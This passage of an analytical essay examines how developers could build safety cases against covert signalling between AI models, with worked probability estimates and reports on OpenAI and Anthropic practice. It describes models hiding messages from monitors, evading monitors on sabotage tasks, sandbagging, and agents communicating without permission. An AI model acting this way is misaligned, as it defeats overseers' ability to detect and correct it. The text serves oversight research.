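- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim is about what training rewards, and the next two are about what models tend to do. The fourth determines how much weight the second and third deserve, because finding no misconduct offers little reassurance if nobody would have noticed it.

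The four claims could outline a case about covert signalling. To support the first, the developer would show from training records that sharing forbidden information did not raise the models' scores, or that training reliably penalised it even when it was hidden. This evidence doesn't depend on how the models behave in a test. A model that recognises evaluations can spoil the evidence about its tendencies, but it can't change a securely stored record of how a grader scored it in the past.

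For the second and third claims, the developer would need trials that gave the models a reason to signal, along with records of real work. The fourth claim would require evidence that the developer's methods could detect a signal between these models. Denamganaï's method detected a code between sellers whose messages looked innocent, but the developer would have to show that it also works on the models and tasks in question.

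Even together, these claims don't rule out a model signalling for a reason nobody anticipated. The rest of the case should therefore rely on safeguards that limit the damage regardless of the models' capabilities or propensities, such as restrictions on which agents can contact each other and what they can change.

The arrangement with Apollo has limits. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore be unable to check some conclusions. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

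### Combining attempts and successes

Once a model can signal to some extent, a developer can limit the rate of successful signals by measuring attempts and successes separately and multiplying the results. Suppose 3,000 trials without a signal put the limit on attempts at 0.1%, and a separate test puts the limit on successes at 2%. The product is

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

or one message in 50,000. If the success rate rises to 80% and the limit on attempts stays the same, the product becomes

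0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

or one in 1,250. With 20,000 messages a week, this is the difference between a successful signal about every two and a half weeks and 16 a week.

To get back to one in 50,000, the developer would have to lower the limit on attempts to 0.0025%, which takes about 120,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. A safeguard that stopped 39 of every 40 successful signals would have the same effect.

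The combined limit is also less certain than either of its parts. If the developer is 95% confident in each limit, it can guarantee only 90% confidence that both are correct. Using a 97.5% limit for each would restore the overall confidence to 95%, but would raise the limit on attempts from 0.10% to about 0.12%.

#### Measuring success where attempts occur

A bigger problem is that the two measurements may describe different situations. A model may attempt to signal only when it has a good chance of success, as GPT-4 seemed to do with inside information. Suppose 1% of messages offer such favourable conditions:

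| | Ordinary conditions | Favourable conditions | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that the model attempts to signal | 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that an attempt would succeed | 1.2% | 80% | 2% |
| Chance of a successful signal | 0% | 8% | 0.08% |

If a model attempts covert signalling unprompted in 0.1% of messages, and only under conditions where 80% of attempts succeed, it will signal successfully in one message in 1,250. Separate tests could accurately measure the 0.1% attempt rate and a 2% success rate when the model is told to signal in a random sample of messages. Multiplying these rates would give one successful signal in 50,000 messages, which is too low because the 2% includes conditions under which the model doesn't attempt to signal unprompted.

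Evaluators should measure how often signalling succeeds in the same situations in which models attempt it. If models attempt to signal in some trials, evaluators can recreate those trials, instruct the models to signal, and count the successes. If no model attempts to signal in any trial, the trials give only an upper limit on the attempt rate, and there are no attempts to recreate. The cautious choice is then to use the highest success rate in any situation the models are likely to meet, even if those situations are rare.

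#### Copies of one model

Multiplying the probabilities for two models also assumes that the models act independently. For a signal to get through, the sender must start signalling and the receiver must look for a hidden message. If each model does its part in one situation in 1,000 and the two are independent, both would do so in one situation in a million.

Two copies of a model are not independent, because whatever leads one copy to start signalling may lead the other to look for a signal. If the receiver looks for one in half of the situations where the sender starts, the joint rate is

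0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the estimate that assumes independence. In the worst case, the copies always act together, and the rate is one in 1,000. A safety case should use this worst case unless the evaluator has tested the copies together and counted how often both took part.

Assuming that failures are independent can also make monitoring look better than it is. If two monitors each miss 10% of signals independently, 1% get past both. If the monitors are copies of one model and miss the same signals, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. The problem is worse when the monitor is also a copy of the models it watches, because it may share their tendency to signal covertly.

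Using different models does not guarantee that their failures are independent, because they may have learned from much of the same text, or one may have trained on the other's outputs. The developer needs to measure how often they fail together.

### What developers report

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

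The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines saying that developers should track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and should keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. The tracking would help show whether a clean test record is informative, and the restriction on graders would remove one accidental incentive for models to hide their reasoning. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

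卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge a safety case. Someone other than the case's author writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. For covert signalling, the dissenter could ask which partner models the evaluator left out, or why a low score should count as the best the models can do.

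By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also described having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of their restrictions, including by communicating with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

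This exercise is close to a test of signalling between models, but it is meant to test whether the isolation holds. A plain-language message sent through an unguarded route would count as a success for the attackers, as it should after the message board incident. The exercise doesn't show whether agents that are allowed to talk could hide something in their messages. Using models as the attackers partly addresses the worry that human red teams will fall behind, but if a model holds back, the restrictions will look stronger than they are.

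The OpenAI overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety does not mention any test of signalling between models, but it is a summary, so OpenAI may have run such a test and left it out. The related results concern a single model and the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

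The evidence about Astra's tendencies is more favourable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a monitor may flag a model less often because the model behaves better or because its misbehaviour is harder to see. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both misbehaved equally often. A developer should therefore report how well its monitors detect each model's misbehaviour along with the number of flags. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

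Anthropic uses evidence that its models are unable to hide misconduct to support its findings about their propensities. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that its assessment found no dangerous, consistent misaligned goals and that the model was unable to undermine this assessment. It supports the second claim partly with evaluations of steganography and the model's limited opportunity for collusion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If the models probably could not hide serious misconduct, then the absence of observed misconduct is evidence that there was little.

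This use of a low score is easier to defend than a claim that the model could do no harm, because the model only has to be unable to fool one assessment, under conditions the developer controls. But it makes the evidence about propensity depend on the evidence about capability. If a new model is much better at covert signalling, the developer can no longer claim inability and also has less reason to trust the finding that the model behaves well. A safety case that treats the two kinds of evidence as independent will be overconfident.

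The argument from limited opportunity also depends on how people use the model. A single assistant answering one person has few chances to collude, but hundreds of agents run by one developer on related tasks have many more. Trying to isolate the agents may not remove those chances, as the message board at OpenAI showed.

### When to test again

A safety case describes particular models in a particular system, so it can become out of date even if every statement in it was true at the time. These changes and findings should each lead to a new test:

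| Change or finding | Part of the case it weakens | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains a model further | The tested models are the ones in use | Ability and tendency |
| The models get a new tool, or the monitor changes | Conditions in use are no more favourable | Success rate under the new conditions |
| A new model joins the system | The evaluator has tested every partner | Success rate of each new pair |
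| A better prompt raises the score | The test brought out the models' best | Ability of every model in use |
| A model underperforms on purpose | The models did not hold back | Ability, after training to remove sandbagging |
| Models recognise more of the tests | A clean record reflects normal behaviour | Tendency, using records of real work |
| Training turns out to have rewarded hidden information | Training gave no reason to signal | Tendency under similar incentives |
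| Agents communicate without permission | Attempts are rare | Tendency, in groups as well as pairs |

Some developers already have rules for a few of these. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months. A fixed schedule is a useful fallback, but a new partner or tool can invalidate a signalling test well before the next scheduled review.

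Incidents can reveal problems that no scheduled test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks, made available to a few employees, failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations and improve the model's training, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Repeating the original evaluations would not have been enough, because they had missed these failures.

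An incident in one system can also weaken the safety case for another. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A developer whose safety case assumes that agents rarely communicate without permission should likewise reconsider that assumption after the incident at OpenAI, even if it has no record of its own agents doing so.

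The developer should decide before the first test how large a change would invalidate the case. Otherwise it will be tempting to explain away each new result. Suppose the highest acceptable rate is one successful signal in 10,000 messages. If the models attempt to signal in at most 0.1% of messages, the case fails once the success rate of those attempts reaches 10%. The developer could commit to running a full new evaluation if any quick check finds a success rate above 5%, and to separating the models until that evaluation is complete. OpenAI's guidelines reportedly include a similar rule, which calls for a plan to pause all affected training immediately if a new problem might invalidate the safety case.
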